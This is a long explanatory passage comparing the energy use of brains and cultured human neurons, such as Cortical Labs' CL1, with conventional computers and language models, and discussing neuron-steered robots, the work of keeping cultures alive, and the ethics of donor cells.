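The brain accounts for about 2 percent of a person's weight and 20 percent of the body's energy use at rest, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues' *The metabolic costs of cognition* (2025). Nearly all of this energy comes from glucose, which cells break down to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. Sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires or receives an excitatory signal, and pumps in its membrane then use one ATP molecule for every three ions they remove. Physiologists can therefore estimate how much energy signalling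 uses by counting ions.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, did this for rodents. Grey matter is the part of the brain that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of the synapses. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) revised the budget in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*:

| Use of signalling energy in the cortex | 2001 | 2012 |
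|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving side of synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Keeping up the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling chemical signals, and other costs | 6% | 9% |

The revision changes only the estimate of how much sodium enters a neuron during a spike. Potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, so the cell has to let in more sodium than the change in voltage strictly requires. The 2001 budget used a figure of four times the minimum, measured in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, but neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 1.24 times the minimum. Multiplying the 47 units of energy for spikes by 1.24/4 gives about 15, which lowers the total from 100 to 68. Spikes then account for a little over a fifth of the total.

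Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly into processing information. They blocked other processes one at a time in slices of young rat brain, and found that cells use a lot of energy to rebuild their internal skeleton and make fats. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that concentrating on a task adds only about 5 percent, or roughly one watt, to the brain's resting consumption, so most of its 20 watts goes to keeping it alive and ready.

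Levy and Calvert (2021), as quoted in *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence*, estimated that computing in the cortex uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the receptors that take in and combine signals use the most energy. The estimate evidently depends on what counts as computing. The 0.1 watts covers only part of the brain's energy use, so it isn't comparable to a processor's total power use.

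### Why brains run on so little

Neurons save energy mainly by firing rarely. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that one extra spike per second from every cortical neuron would raise oxygen use by 145 millilitres an hour for each 100 grams of grey matter. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so this increase would take about 0.85 watts per 100 grams, or perhaps half a watt after the 2012 correction. The whole human brain uses only about 1.4 watts per 100 grams. The calculation is for rodents, whose neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than ours, so the figures don't transfer exactly, but frequent firing clearly uses a lot of energy. From their 2001 energy budget, Attwell and Laughlin predicted that brains would use codes in which no more than 15 percent of neurons are active at once.

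Deep networks usually run on processors that multiply every weight, whether or not it matters for the current input. If 1,000 units feed into another 1,000, the processor does a million multiplications, and with 10,000 on each side it does 100 million. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this growth with the brain, where energy use rises only in proportion to the number of neurons. Engineers have partly closed this gap by designing many large language models to activate only a fraction of their weights for each word.

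Computers use more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes an estimate of 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 65,000 times as much. A synapse's strength is stored where it is used, so the brain spends no energy fetching it from a separate memory.

A spike uses about 120 million ATP molecules, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. Burning one molecule of glucose releases about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules and yields around 31 ATP, so each ATP requires about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of fuel and a spike requires about 18 picojoules (18 × 10⁻¹² joules). That is as much energy as 900 of the computer's additions, but only a seventieth of the energy of one fetch. Data centres use less energy on fetching per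 request by handling many users' requests together, so that each fetched weight serves all of them. A robot that processes one camera frame at a time can't do this, which is one reason to expect brain-like designs to help robots more than data centres.

Brains are also slow. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, while a transistor switches in less than a billionth. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, treats this slowness as a handicap. Neurons can't handle much energy in a given volume, which restricts how much information they can carry. Electronics can also save energy by running slower, because slower circuits can run at lower voltages. The energy needed to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to a quarter.

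### A dish of neurons and its support

Dividing the brain's power among its 86 billion neurons gives an estimate of tissue power for a culture:

20 W / (86 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.23 × 10⁻⁹ W, or 0.23 nanowatts per neuron

200,000 × 0.23 nW ≈ 47 × 10⁻⁶ W, or 47 microwatts

The median of 22.7 watts that Zhou and colleagues measured for a CL1 is about 490,000 times higher. It comes from 96,186 readings across 67 units, roughly one every two minutes from each. The lowest 1 percent of readings were at or below 10.6 watts and the highest 1 percent at or above 25.5, and the ratio stays in the hundreds of thousands at either value. A CL1 uses slightly more power than a human brain but supports about 430,000 times fewer neurons.

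Neurons in a dish may not use 0.23 nanowatts each. The brain's average includes tens of billions of granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny. Estimates of the ATP that rodent neurons spend on signalling show how much cells differ:

| Type of neuron | ATP molecules per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Granule cell (cerebellum) | 0.13 billion | 0.02 nW |
| Average neuron in grey matter | 2.2 billion | 0.33 nW |
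| Purkinje cell (cerebellum) | 8.2 billion | 1.2 nW |

The cerebellar figures come from Howarth and colleagues, converted to watts using the amount of fuel needed to make ATP, as worked out above. Cultures made from cortical cells might use more than 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, or they might use less, because young neurons in a dish have fewer synapses than those in an adult brain and get no input from sense organs. Even 200,000 Purkinje cells would use only a quarter of a milliwatt, so this uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with the unit. The number of neurons affects the comparison about as much. Zhou and colleagues' recipe implies that the cortical cultures in their final tests contained only 100,000 neurons, which doubles the ratio to nearly a million. Some descriptions give the CL1 800,000 neurons, which lowers the ratio to about 120,000.

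Enthusiasts and critics can both quote accurate numbers because the cells use far less energy than the unit that houses them. Hon Weng Chong, Cortical Labs' chief executive, says the CL1 needs less energy than a handheld calculator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. A solar-powered calculator runs on a fraction of a milliwatt, so this could well be true of the cells, but the unit draws 22.7 watts, tens of thousands of times more than the calculator. All of that power goes to the equipment, because the cells get their energy from glucose in the liquid around them.

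### Energy per move

At the faster of the two best speeds in the grid task, a move takes six seconds and a CL1 uses 136 joules in that time. At the slower speed, both figures double.

The DQN that played the same game had eight hidden units. If its only input was the smell signal and it output a value for each of the three actions, each decision took 1 × 8 + 8 × 3 = 32 multiplications. If a cheap microcontroller, the kind of processor found in a thermostat, needs 1,000 operations per decision, including those multiplications, and each operation uses a nanojoule, a decision uses a millionth of a joule.

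This comparison favors the microcontroller, because the culture's figure includes waiting time and the microcontroller's doesn't. The next table assumes round figures for the microcontroller's power and calculates its energy use over the full six seconds in two different ways. It also includes the workstation with a graphics processor that Zhou and colleagues compare with the CL1. They put the workstation's consumption at 579 to 641 watts.

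| What is counted | Energy per six-second move |
|---|---|
| CL1 unit | 136 J |
| The living cells alone | 0.00028 J |
| Microcontroller, calculation only | 0.000001 J |
| Microcontroller that sleeps between moves at 5 microwatts | 0.00003 J |
| Microcontroller that stays awake at 10 milliwatts | 0.06 J |
| Workstation that stays on at 600 watts | 3,600 J |

The CL1 uses less energy than the workstation only if the workstation spends six seconds on a decision it could make in a tiny fraction of a second. The CL1 uses more than 2,000 times as much energy as any version of the microcontroller. Even without counting the energy for life support, the cells would use about nine times as much as a processor that sleeps between moves. They would use less only if the processor stayed active between moves, which it doesn't need to do.

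The cultures still use more energy than the DQN when training and tuning are counted. A laptop that simulates 600 moves a second would get through the 1.4 million moves of the DQN search in 40 minutes and, at 50 watts, use 0.03 kilowatt-hours. The cultures' search for good stimulation settings used about 91 kilowatt-hours. Repeating every DQN setting a hundred times to average out luck would raise the laptop's total to only about 3 kilowatt-hours.

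The task suits software unusually well because a tiny network can learn it. Cells would compare better on a task that requires a very large network, although large networks use less energy per answer than people often assume. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including cooling and idle machines. A CL1 uses about that much energy in six of its faster moves on the grid.

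### Can more cells share the overhead?

Supporters can reply that life support is an overhead, and that a larger system would spread it over more cells. If support takes S watts and each of n neurons uses p watts, then

power per neuron = p + S / n

The human body is good evidence that neural tissue can run on far less supporting power than a CL1 uses. The body uses about 100 watts at rest, of which the brain takes 20, leaving four watts for the rest of the body for each watt of brain. Even this overestimates the support the brain needs, because the body has other functions. A CL1 needs almost half a million watts for each watt its tissue uses. Nothing in physics rules out a machine much closer to the body's ratio.

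However, the cells in the present design use far less power than their support. If a CL1's 22.7 watts never rose, the unit would have to hold about 98 billion neurons, more than a human brain, before the cells used as much power as their support. But the support power would rise, because more cells need more oxygen and nutrients, as well as more electrodes and amplifiers if they are to exchange more information with the computer.

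The systems now under construction add units instead of enlarging them, so the units don't share overhead. Tom's Hardware reports plans for 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore, which would draw about 2.7 and 22.7 kilowatts at the median reading. At 200,000 neurons a unit, the Singapore site at full size would hold twice as many neurons as a mouse brain, which would use only about 23 milliwatts at 0.23 nanowatts per neuron. Cortical Labs' 15-unit HIVE system would draw about 340 watts with every unit running. Its best grid score was twice that of the best single unit, but it may have used up to 15 times the power.

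If a thousand cultures shared one warm cabinet and one set of pumps, which together used 100 watts, and each culture had electronics that used one watt, support would use 1.1 watts per culture. That is about a twentieth of today's figure, but still 24,000 times the cells' own power, and a six-second move would use 6.6 joules. More efficient support wouldn't shorten the moves, because the time is spent delivering pulses slowly enough for the cells to respond and then giving them feedback. Faster learning methods could therefore save as much energy as better incubators.

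### What growing the cells would add

The CL1 readings start once the culture is in the unit. Before that, technicians grow stem cells into neurons over 30 to 40 days, freeze them in liquid nitrogen, thaw them and place them on a coated chip. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the chips then spent 60 days at 37 °C in air with 5 percent carbon dioxide, and staff replaced half the liquid three times a week, about 26 times in total. Staff also changed the liquid by hand every day during the final tests, and the CL1 readings did not include this work.

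Zhou and colleagues give no energy figures for this work, but the incubator's energy use can be roughly estimated. If it averages 100 watts and holds 50 chips, it would use 144 kilowatt-hours over 60 days, or 2.9 per chip. That is about 500 times the energy of one 15-minute session on the grid, and about as much as a CL1 uses in five days. If a culture lives for the full six months in its unit, the unit would use about 100 kilowatt-hours, so the incubator would add little. If the culture fails after a week, the incubator would account for a much larger share of the total.

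A culture that uses 47 microwatts burns only about 47 milligrams of glucose in six months. Making sterile liquid and purified growth factors, running freezers and ventilating the laboratory probably take more energy. A complete account would include that energy, as well as the energy used by the factories that make computer chips. Both would count for the CL1, since it contains a computer as well as a culture.

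### A childhood and a training run

Advocates often compare a person's upbringing with the training of a large model. Twenty years at 20 watts comes to

20 W × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours, or 3.5 megawatt-hours

Published estimates of the energy used to train large models vary a lot, even for the same model. BGR's *World's First Bioprocessor Made With Human Brain Tissue* reports that FinalSpark, the Swiss company that rents out organoids, puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10 gigawatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues estimated 1.287 gigawatt-hours in 2021, about an eighth as much. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported in 2024 that training took 30.84 million processor-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to 21.6 gigawatt-hours. The last row of the table is a hypothetical training run at today's scale.

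| What is counted | Megawatt-hours | Compared with one brain for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain for 20 years | 3.5 | 1 |
| The whole body at rest for 20 years | 17.5 | 5 |
| GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues' estimate | 1,287 | 370 |
| GPT-3, FinalSpark's figure | 10,000 | 2,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chips only | 21,600 | 6,200 |
| A 100-megawatt data centre for 100 days | 240,000 | 68,000 |

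The brain's row is based on constant power, although Jamadar and colleagues note that a young child's brain can account for up to half of the body's basic energy needs. It also leaves out parents, teachers, schools and the energy used to produce food, which in rich countries is several times the energy in the food itself. The Llama figure leaves out cooling, the rest of the computers, failed runs and all the experiments before the final one. No row includes evolution or chip manufacturing.

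People and language models also end up with different abilities. A 20-year-old can cook, drive and look after a baby. A language model can't do any of these on its own, but it can answer questions in dozens of languages on subjects that no single person has studied. A person uses far less energy to learn than a model does, but anyone with the model's weights can copy it, so the energy used in training can be spread over many users. If 100 million people shared the hypothetical 240-gigawatt-hour run, each person's share would be 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which is what a brain uses in five days. Measured per person served, the model may therefore use less energy than a human learner.

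Comparisons between using a model and using a brain also depend on what is counted. A median Gemini prompt uses 864 joules, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. If the answer saves someone ten minutes of work, the prompt has used far less than the 12,000 joules their brain uses in that time, but slightly more than the 600 joules that concentrating adds, at about one watt for 600 seconds. The brain would have used the rest anyway. Jobs in which a model reasons at length or works for hours with software tools use much more energy than a median prompt.

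### Where the million-fold claim comes from

The claim that biology is a million times more efficient has several versions, and they don't all measure the same thing. The oldest divides a computer's power draw by the brain's. *ATP consumption in molecular signaling of CA1 Hippocampus neurons* (Rasumov and De Schutter, 2015) states that the brain uses a million times less energy than the fastest supercomputer, with comparable performance on many demanding tasks. Chiel and colleagues make a similar comparison with today's largest machine, Frontier, which draws 21 million watts, about a million times the brain's 20 watts. But Frontier spends its power on jobs such as simulating the climate, which a brain can't do. The ratio also reflects the size of the machine, and against the laptop in the previous example, the brain's advantage would be a factor of 2.5.

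Companies and journalists then applied the number for brains to cell cultures. FinalSpark said its living processors "consume a million times less power than traditional digital processors", according to Tom's Hardware's *World's first bioprocessor uses 16 human brain organoids*. In Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*, co-founder Fred Jordan described a 100,000-fold saving as the company's goal. "Goal" is more accurate, because nobody has yet measured such a saving on a task that both kinds of system can do.

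National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* gives a range of one million to ten billion and attributes it to research at Johns Hopkins University. The top of the range matches an illustrative calculation that Smirnova and colleagues made for whole brains, not as a forecast for organoids.

The largest numbers come from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They started with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate ten million neurons. They multiplied by ten for a whole mouse brain and by another thousand for a human one:

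270 kW × 10 × 1,000 = 2.7 gigawatts

A figure from Stiefel and Coggan now appears in articles about the CL1. Thibault Geoui's profile of the company, *Cortical Labs* (2025), says that replicating the brain's abilities in silicon would take 2.7 gigawatts, 135 million times the brain's 20 watts, and that biological computing could bring a 900-million-fold improvement. The 2.7 gigawatts and the 900 million both trace back to Stiefel and Coggan, who assume a 12-watt brain. The ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts is 225 million, but they state it as 900 million. They then multiply by 30,000, because the simulation needed more than eight hours to cover one second of biological time, and arrive at 27 trillion. Their own energy figures, 7.8 × 10¹³ joules for a simulated second and 12 joules for a real one, give a ratio of 6.5 trillion.

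The choice of comparison matters more than these slips. The simulation calculated how currents flow through the branches of each neuron, which a computer doesn't have to do to perform the same task as neurons. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it would have to carry out the same amount of computation. They add that a thousand-fold saving from leaving out biological detail would not be enough. They assume that all the detail contributes to intelligence, which is the point in dispute. Language models write working software with units far simpler than the ones Stiefel and Coggan say "will certainly not suffice".

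Rating both systems in operations per second per watt doesn't avoid the problem. Zhou and colleagues, who reject that rating for cultures, quote an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations a second. But the result depends almost entirely on how many operations the brain is supposed to perform. Current AI processors manage very roughly a trillion simple operations per joule, which gives:

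| Assumed brain equivalent (operations per second) | Power a computer would need | Compared with 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 W | Half |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 50 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 W | 50,000 times |

Counting only the arithmetic that people can do gives an absurd result in the other direction. Someone doing long division at one digit a second performs 0.05 operations per joule. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs told Scientific American that a pocket calculator would outperform him at long division.

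The simulation figures do support a narrower claim, that growing neurons to find out how they respond to a drug is several million times more energy-efficient than simulating them in the detail of the Blue Brain method. Simulating the 200,000 neurons on a CL1 for one second by that method would take about 156 million joules. The CL1 uses 22.7 joules in that time, including all its life support.

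## Robots steered by living cells, and the work of keeping cells alive

Researchers have been connecting living neurons to machines for more than 20 years. The robots they have built are best read as individual case reports. They show that cells can take part in controlling a machine, but determining whether cells do this well would require repeated trials against other controllers.

### From a simulated animal to a robot dog

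Thomas DeMarse, Steve Potter and colleagues began in 2001 by using the firing of rat neurons to move a simulated animal. Potter's group later used physical robots. DeMarse connected about 25,000 rat neurons to a flight simulator. Software turned the aircraft's tilt into pulses and the cells' responses into movements of the controls. In 2008 Kevin Warwick's group at the University of Reading used rat neurons to steer a small wheeled robot away from walls. The neurons stayed in an incubator and exchanged signals with the robot over Bluetooth.

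In August 2025, a team at the University of California San Diego used an organoid to steer a robot dog around obstacles, according to WATTBA's *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026). When the robot detected an obstacle, the organoid received a stimulus, and its response turned the robot within 50 milliseconds. This was a reflex, which neural tissue can produce without learning anything.

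A small culture of human neurons directed a robot dog from Cortical Labs towards a target on a simple map, as Nield (2026) describes in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*. McRae (2026) also covered the robot on 20 October 2026, in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*.

Ordinary software handled much of the robot dog's control. *Un chien robot guidé par des neurones humains vivants* (Adrien, 2026) describes the usual encoder and decoder, with the decoder producing movement commands. *Cientistas criaram um cão robô controlado por células cerebrais humanas* (Vítor M., 2026) reports that the neurons did not replace all of the robot's control systems. The robot's own controller presumably handled balance and leg movements. If the cells chose between going forward, left and right, as in the grid task, each choice carried at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6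 bits, while a typical robot dog has 12 motors that need new commands hundreds of times a second.

Reports differ on whether the cells were on the robot. Nield describes the dog as fitted out with neurons, which suggests that they were. Coirault (2026), in *Des scientifiques ont connecté des neurones humains à un chien robot*, says they were in a box a few metres away. Coirault's account is more specific, and more plausible given how much equipment the cells need.

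Nield gives no success rate, number of attempts or comparison with a dog steered by random spikes, which would sometimes reach the target by luck. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs calls the dog "a simple demonstration".

Kagan justifies using cells by arguing that robots now move very well but still struggle to decide where and when to act, especially when conditions change. The demonstration doesn't test whether cells help with such decisions, since a few lines of code can turn a robot towards a known target. A better test would block the dog's path or swap the meaning of left and right, then count how many moves the cells and a conventional controller each need to recover.

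### Honda's interest

The robot dog appears to be Cortical Labs' own project, separate from the grid study with Honda Research Institute Europe. Daniel Tanneberg, a senior scientist at the institute, told Nield that the collaboration lets Honda investigate "fundamentally different approaches to intelligent agents". He sees potential in energy efficiency, robustness and adaptation, but also "many challenges". The grid study provides some evidence of adaptation, since the cultures needed fewer episodes than DQN, but little of energy efficiency, given the power that the life support uses.

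Honda has not shown a vehicle controlled by living neurons. The joint paper by Zhou and colleagues mentions robotic control as a long-term possibility but does not discuss cars.

The grid study's methods would be far too slow for driving. At the faster of the two speeds that worked best, a culture received pulses for two seconds before each move. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in that time, and 83 metres by the time the feedback has finished. Much of the delay comes from encoding information as pulse rates. At the lowest rate, four pulses a second, the pulses are a quarter of a second apart, so a window of a tenth of a second might contain none. The San Diego organoid was fast because it only had to respond to a stimulus, not distinguish between pulse rates.

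### What the cells need

Besides a steady 37 °C, cultures need air with extra carbon dioxide, usually about 5 percent. The gas controls the acidity of the medium, the liquid that covers the cells. It dissolves to form a weak acid, which bicarbonate in the medium balances:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(B / (0.03 × P))

B is the concentration of bicarbonate in millimoles per litre and P is the pressure of carbon dioxide in millimetres of mercury. With B at 24 and P at 36, which corresponds to about 5 percent carbon dioxide in humid air at sea level, the pH is about 7.4. Halving the carbon dioxide raises the pH by 0.3, three times the width of the normal range for human blood. Because the pH depends on the pressure of carbon dioxide rather than its percentage, an incubator on a drone would need a higher percentage of carbon dioxide as the drone climbed.

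The medium also feeds the cells and carries away their waste, so it needs regular replacement. In *Dynamic Sampling of Non-Stationary Spontaneous Activity in Dissociated Neuronal Networks* (2026), Takehana, Akita and Takahashi used about one millilitre per chip and could rely on stable recordings for only about 34 hours. Evaporation is a problem with so little liquid. If a tenth of the water evaporates, everything dissolved in the rest becomes 11 percent more concentrated.

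Everything that touches the cells has to be sterile, because a culture has no immune system. A single bacterium that divides every half hour could have 17 million descendants after 12 hours. Zhou and colleagues added antibiotics to the medium, but people still had to change it by hand every day for three of the study's four groups of cultures. The fourth group relied on the CL1's pump, which can exchange the medium automatically.

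Growing human stem cells into neurons and letting them mature on a chip takes about three months, but the mouse neurons in Kim, Dou and colleagues' *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026) matured within two weeks.

### Lifespan, price and installations

Cortical Labs says that a CL1 can keep neurons alive for up to six months. FinalSpark gives a figure of about 100 days for its organoids. Anyone running a fleet of robots would therefore need a steady supply of new cultures:

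cultures growing at any time = robots × growing time / working life

If each culture takes three months to grow and then works for six months, 1,000 robots would require about 2,000 replacement cultures a year, with 500 in incubators at all times, even if none fails early.

The unit costs about $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. At that price, the 120 units planned for Melbourne would cost $4.2 million and the 1,000 planned for Singapore $35 million. The Singapore site is a partnership with DayOne, a data centre company. Tarre (2026) reported in *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* that Cortical Labs had opened its Cortical Cloud to users worldwide by April 2026. Zhou and colleagues took their power readings from 67 units in that service, so at least that many have been running.

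These sites will not do the work of an ordinary data centre. Live Science's *New data center will be partially powered by human brain cells* notes that silicon remains far better at exact calculation and large-scale processing, and that the appeal of neurons is their ability to adapt.

### No two cultures are alike

A trained deep network is stored as a file of weights. Two machines that load the same file give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences, so an engineer can test one copy and then install the same file on a million machines.

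Cultures vary even when technicians prepare them identically. Kim and colleagues recorded the spontaneous activity of more than 500 cultures of mouse motor neurons, all made the same way, and sorted them into four types. They then used many of the cultures as reservoirs. The neurons carried a gene that made them respond to blue light, and the researchers gave the cultures between one and ten flashes in just under a second. A decoder then estimated the number of flashes from the firing that followed.

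| Type | Share of cultures | Spontaneous activity | Accuracy in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | Scattered spikes, no coordination | Poor |
| B | 32% | Bursts about every 10 seconds, with single spikes between them | Mediocre |
| C | 44% | Bursts about every second, with single spikes between them | About 80% |
| D | 17% | Short, regular bursts with few spikes between them | Close behind C |

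Guessing would give 10 percent. The slow bursts in type B cultures often last longer than the input, which blurs the response, so these cultures might do better with slower signals.

Five minutes of spontaneous activity is enough to identify a culture's type, so a lab can screen out poor cultures before training decoders on them. But only 61 percent of these cultures are type C or D, so a factory that needed 1,000 good ones would have to grow about 1,640. The proportions for human cortical cells could be quite different.

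Another approach is to look for settings that suit many cultures, as Zhou and colleagues did in the grid study. They also moved the input electrodes to the centre of the chip because uneven cell coverage had biased their earlier layout.

### Responses that drift

A culture also changes from hour to hour. Kim and colleagues trained each decoder for an hour on 3,600 flash patterns, then tested it over the next 12 hours without further training. Accuracy held for one or two hours and then fell in every type. By about four hours, responses to different patterns had begun to overlap, so the decoder could no longer separate them. The cause is still unclear. For a robot, the time a fixed decoder stays accurate matters more than the six months the cells may survive.

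Drift also happens without a task. Takehana and colleagues recorded nine cultures of rat neurons for 34 hours and tracked the 100 most active of 529 electrodes. By the end, 47.8 percent of the original 100 were no longer among the most active 100.

Their remedy is to keep choosing new electrodes. Software estimates each electrode's firing rate as a / b, where a is a running count of spikes and b is a running total of recording time. Every half hour it multiplies both by 0.7, so that old evidence counts for less, and adds the new readings. Suppose an electrode picks up two spikes a second in one half hour and one a second in the next. Leaving aside the small starting values, the new estimate is

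(0.7 × 3,600 + 1,800) / (0.7 × 1,800 + 1,800) ≈ 1.4 spikes per second

A plain average would give 1.5. The totals for unmonitored electrodes shrink too, which makes their estimates less certain. The software draws a random value from each electrode's plausible range and picks the 100 electrodes with the highest values, so it occasionally rechecks one that it hasn't monitored for a while. At 34 hours, this method captured 17.2 percentage points more of the available activity than a fixed selection. It finds where the cells are firing but does not help a decoder interpret the new firing pattern.

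Kim and colleagues try to reduce the drift. They shine weak, regular pulses of light on the culture to steady its activity, a technique they call chaos control, and report that it improves both accuracy and working life by about 300 percent. The accuracy figure can't refer to the best fresh cultures, because they already scored 80 percent. A fourfold increase would extend a working life of one to two hours to only four to eight hours.

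Engineers could also retrain the decoder regularly. If training takes an hour and the decoder then works for two, a robot would spend a third of its time retraining. Each retraining would shift more of the learning from the cells to the software.

The weights file of a deep network doesn't gradually change on its own. The network can still perform worse over time because its surroundings change, for example when a camera lens gets dirty, but engineers can rule out a change in the network itself by comparing the file with the original.

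### Skills that stay in one dish

The information in a culture's connections might not take up much space. If 200,000 neurons have 1,000 connections each, and every connection needs 18 bits to identify its target and eight to record its strength, the total is

200,000 × 1,000 × 26 = 5.2 × 10⁹ bits, or 650 megabytes

That would fit on any phone, but no instrument can read all those connections in a living culture or write them into another. The second culture would also have different cells in different places, so a connection in the first would have no exact counterpart.

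Kim and colleagues offer a partial solution that they call Knowledge Transplant. They pair an "expert" culture, which has a trained decoder, with a "student" culture that has similar spontaneous activity. They plot each culture's activity as paths through a space with a few dimensions, then transform one set of paths to line up with the other, as one might rotate and stretch one map to fit another. The student can then use the expert's decoder, which cuts its training time by 80 percent, to a few minutes, and improves its performance.

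This could make living reservoirs much more practical, because a decoder could outlast the culture it came from. But the method transfers only what the software has learned, not the changes in the expert culture's synapses. It would not give a new culture the skills that another had learned through its own plasticity, as the Pong and grid cultures are supposed to have done.

Freezing doesn't preserve those skills either. Zhou and colleagues stored their neurons in liquid nitrogen as loose cells, before the cells had formed a network on the chip, so the frozen stock can only be used to start new, untrained cultures.

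It is also unclear how long a skill lasts in the original dish. The pole-balancing organoids lost theirs during a 45-minute rest. Tohoku University's *Living brain cells enable machine learning computations* says that its networks could keep producing a trained signal after training stopped, but only under suitable conditions. The trained weights in that work were in the decoder. Zhou and colleagues avoid the word "memory" because they have not yet defined it within their framework, and they leave how long changes last to future work.

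To test directly whether cultures remember a task, researchers could train a group of them, leave them alone for an hour, a day or a week, and then score their first few moves, before they could relearn it. Untrained cultures of the same age would be the control. Deep networks can forget too, since training on a new task often makes them worse at an old one, but an engineer can save a copy first and go back to it.

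### Putting tissue in a vehicle

Most claims about living neurons in a moving vehicle are inferences from laboratory practice. Vibration need not kill the cells, since brain organoids have survived a trip to the International Space Station and back. Recording from them during vibration is probably harder than keeping them alive, because the signals at the electrodes are often only tens of microvolts. Shaking could move the liquid and the cables, and electric motors would add interference. Kim and colleagues shield their cultures from electrical noise even in a quiet laboratory.

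Temperature is a bigger difference from silicon. Manufacturers commonly design car electronics to work from −40 °C to 85 °C or more, but a culture has to stay close to 37 °C, even when the vehicle is parked. At the median power of a CL1, life support would use about half a kilowatt-hour a day. An electric car could supply that, but a robot dog's 250-watt-hour battery would run out in 11 hours even if the robot stayed still.

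Safety certification may be the hardest obstacle. The industry standard ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for a car's most critical systems. Engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate this rate with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, equal to the full six-month lives of roughly 68,000 cultures. Carmakers avoid tests on that scale by adding up the known failure rates of standard parts, but no such rate exists for neuron cultures, which differ from one dish to the next and change every few hours.

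A manufacturer could make the cells' failures less dangerous by letting the cells only suggest actions, while conventional software checks each suggestion and takes over if necessary. The software would then have to be safe by itself, and the cells would be worth including only if their suggestions improved on what the software could do alone.

### Neurons at the other end of a connection

Keeping the cells away from the robot avoids many of these problems. Potter's group and artists in Australia did this in the early 2000s, when they linked neurons in Atlanta to a drawing arm in Perth over the internet. According to the Cortical Labs website, customers can now run code on their own CL1 or through the Cortical Cloud.

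The connection adds a delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres from Melbourne to Singapore and back. Mobile networks and routing add more. The delay would make little difference for a culture that takes two seconds to choose a move, but it would more than double the reaction time of the San Diego organoid.

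The amount of data sent between the robot and the cells depends on where the encoder and decoder run. If they run on the robot, the connection has to carry the raw recordings, which come to three megabytes a second for 60 electrodes, each producing 25,000 two-byte samples a second. If they run next to the cells, the robot only has to send a sensor reading and receive a move, each a few bytes long.

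Lost connections are a more serious problem. A robot has to be able to stop or carry on safely when it loses contact with the cells, so it needs a conventional controller anyway. Connections are often worst in the remote or hazardous places where Nield suggests neuron-controlled robots could one day work.

Sharing a culture between several robots would spread the cost of a unit, but one robot's pulses could change how the cells respond to another robot. A customer who needs consistent behaviour might have to rent a whole culture, plus a spare to replace it when it dies.

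### Donors and moral status

The human neurons in these systems come from stem cells that laboratories make from a donor's ordinary body cells. The donor may have agreed to medical research without expecting the cells to be used in a commercial robot. A company that sells these robots would need consent that covers this use, and records that link each culture to its donor. If the company had to stop using one donor's cells, it might have to repeat part of the search for stimulation settings with cells from another donor.

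The possibility that neural tissue could suffer is also a business risk. According to an encyclopedia entry on Cortical Labs, *Playing Brains*, the paper on the ethics of DishBrain, concluded that the experiment "does not provide clear evidence for artificial suffering", but that the issue deserves serious attention as the technology grows. Larger or more brain-like tissue would raise the question again, and regulators could then restrict how long or how strongly companies may stimulate the tissue, including with the random pulses that many of these systems use as feedback.

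## Learning rules and circuits copied from neurons into software

Software that copied neurons' learning rules or circuits would need no incubator, donor or daily change of medium, and every robot in a fleet could run the same copy. If neurons learn quickly because of a principle rather than their chemistry, a program that follows the principle should learn quickly too. Researchers have tried copying both the rules by which synapses change and the wiring of particular circuits. Most of what they copied comes from whole animals or from theory, so a success would support the transfer claim but tell us little about cultured neurons.

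### Why backpropagation is hard for neurons

Deep networks get their gradients from a procedure called backpropagation. The computer runs the network forwards, measures the error at the output, then works back through the layers and gives each unit a share of the blame:

δ_j = f′(a_j) × Σ_k w_kj × δ_k

Δw_ji = −η × δ_j × x_i

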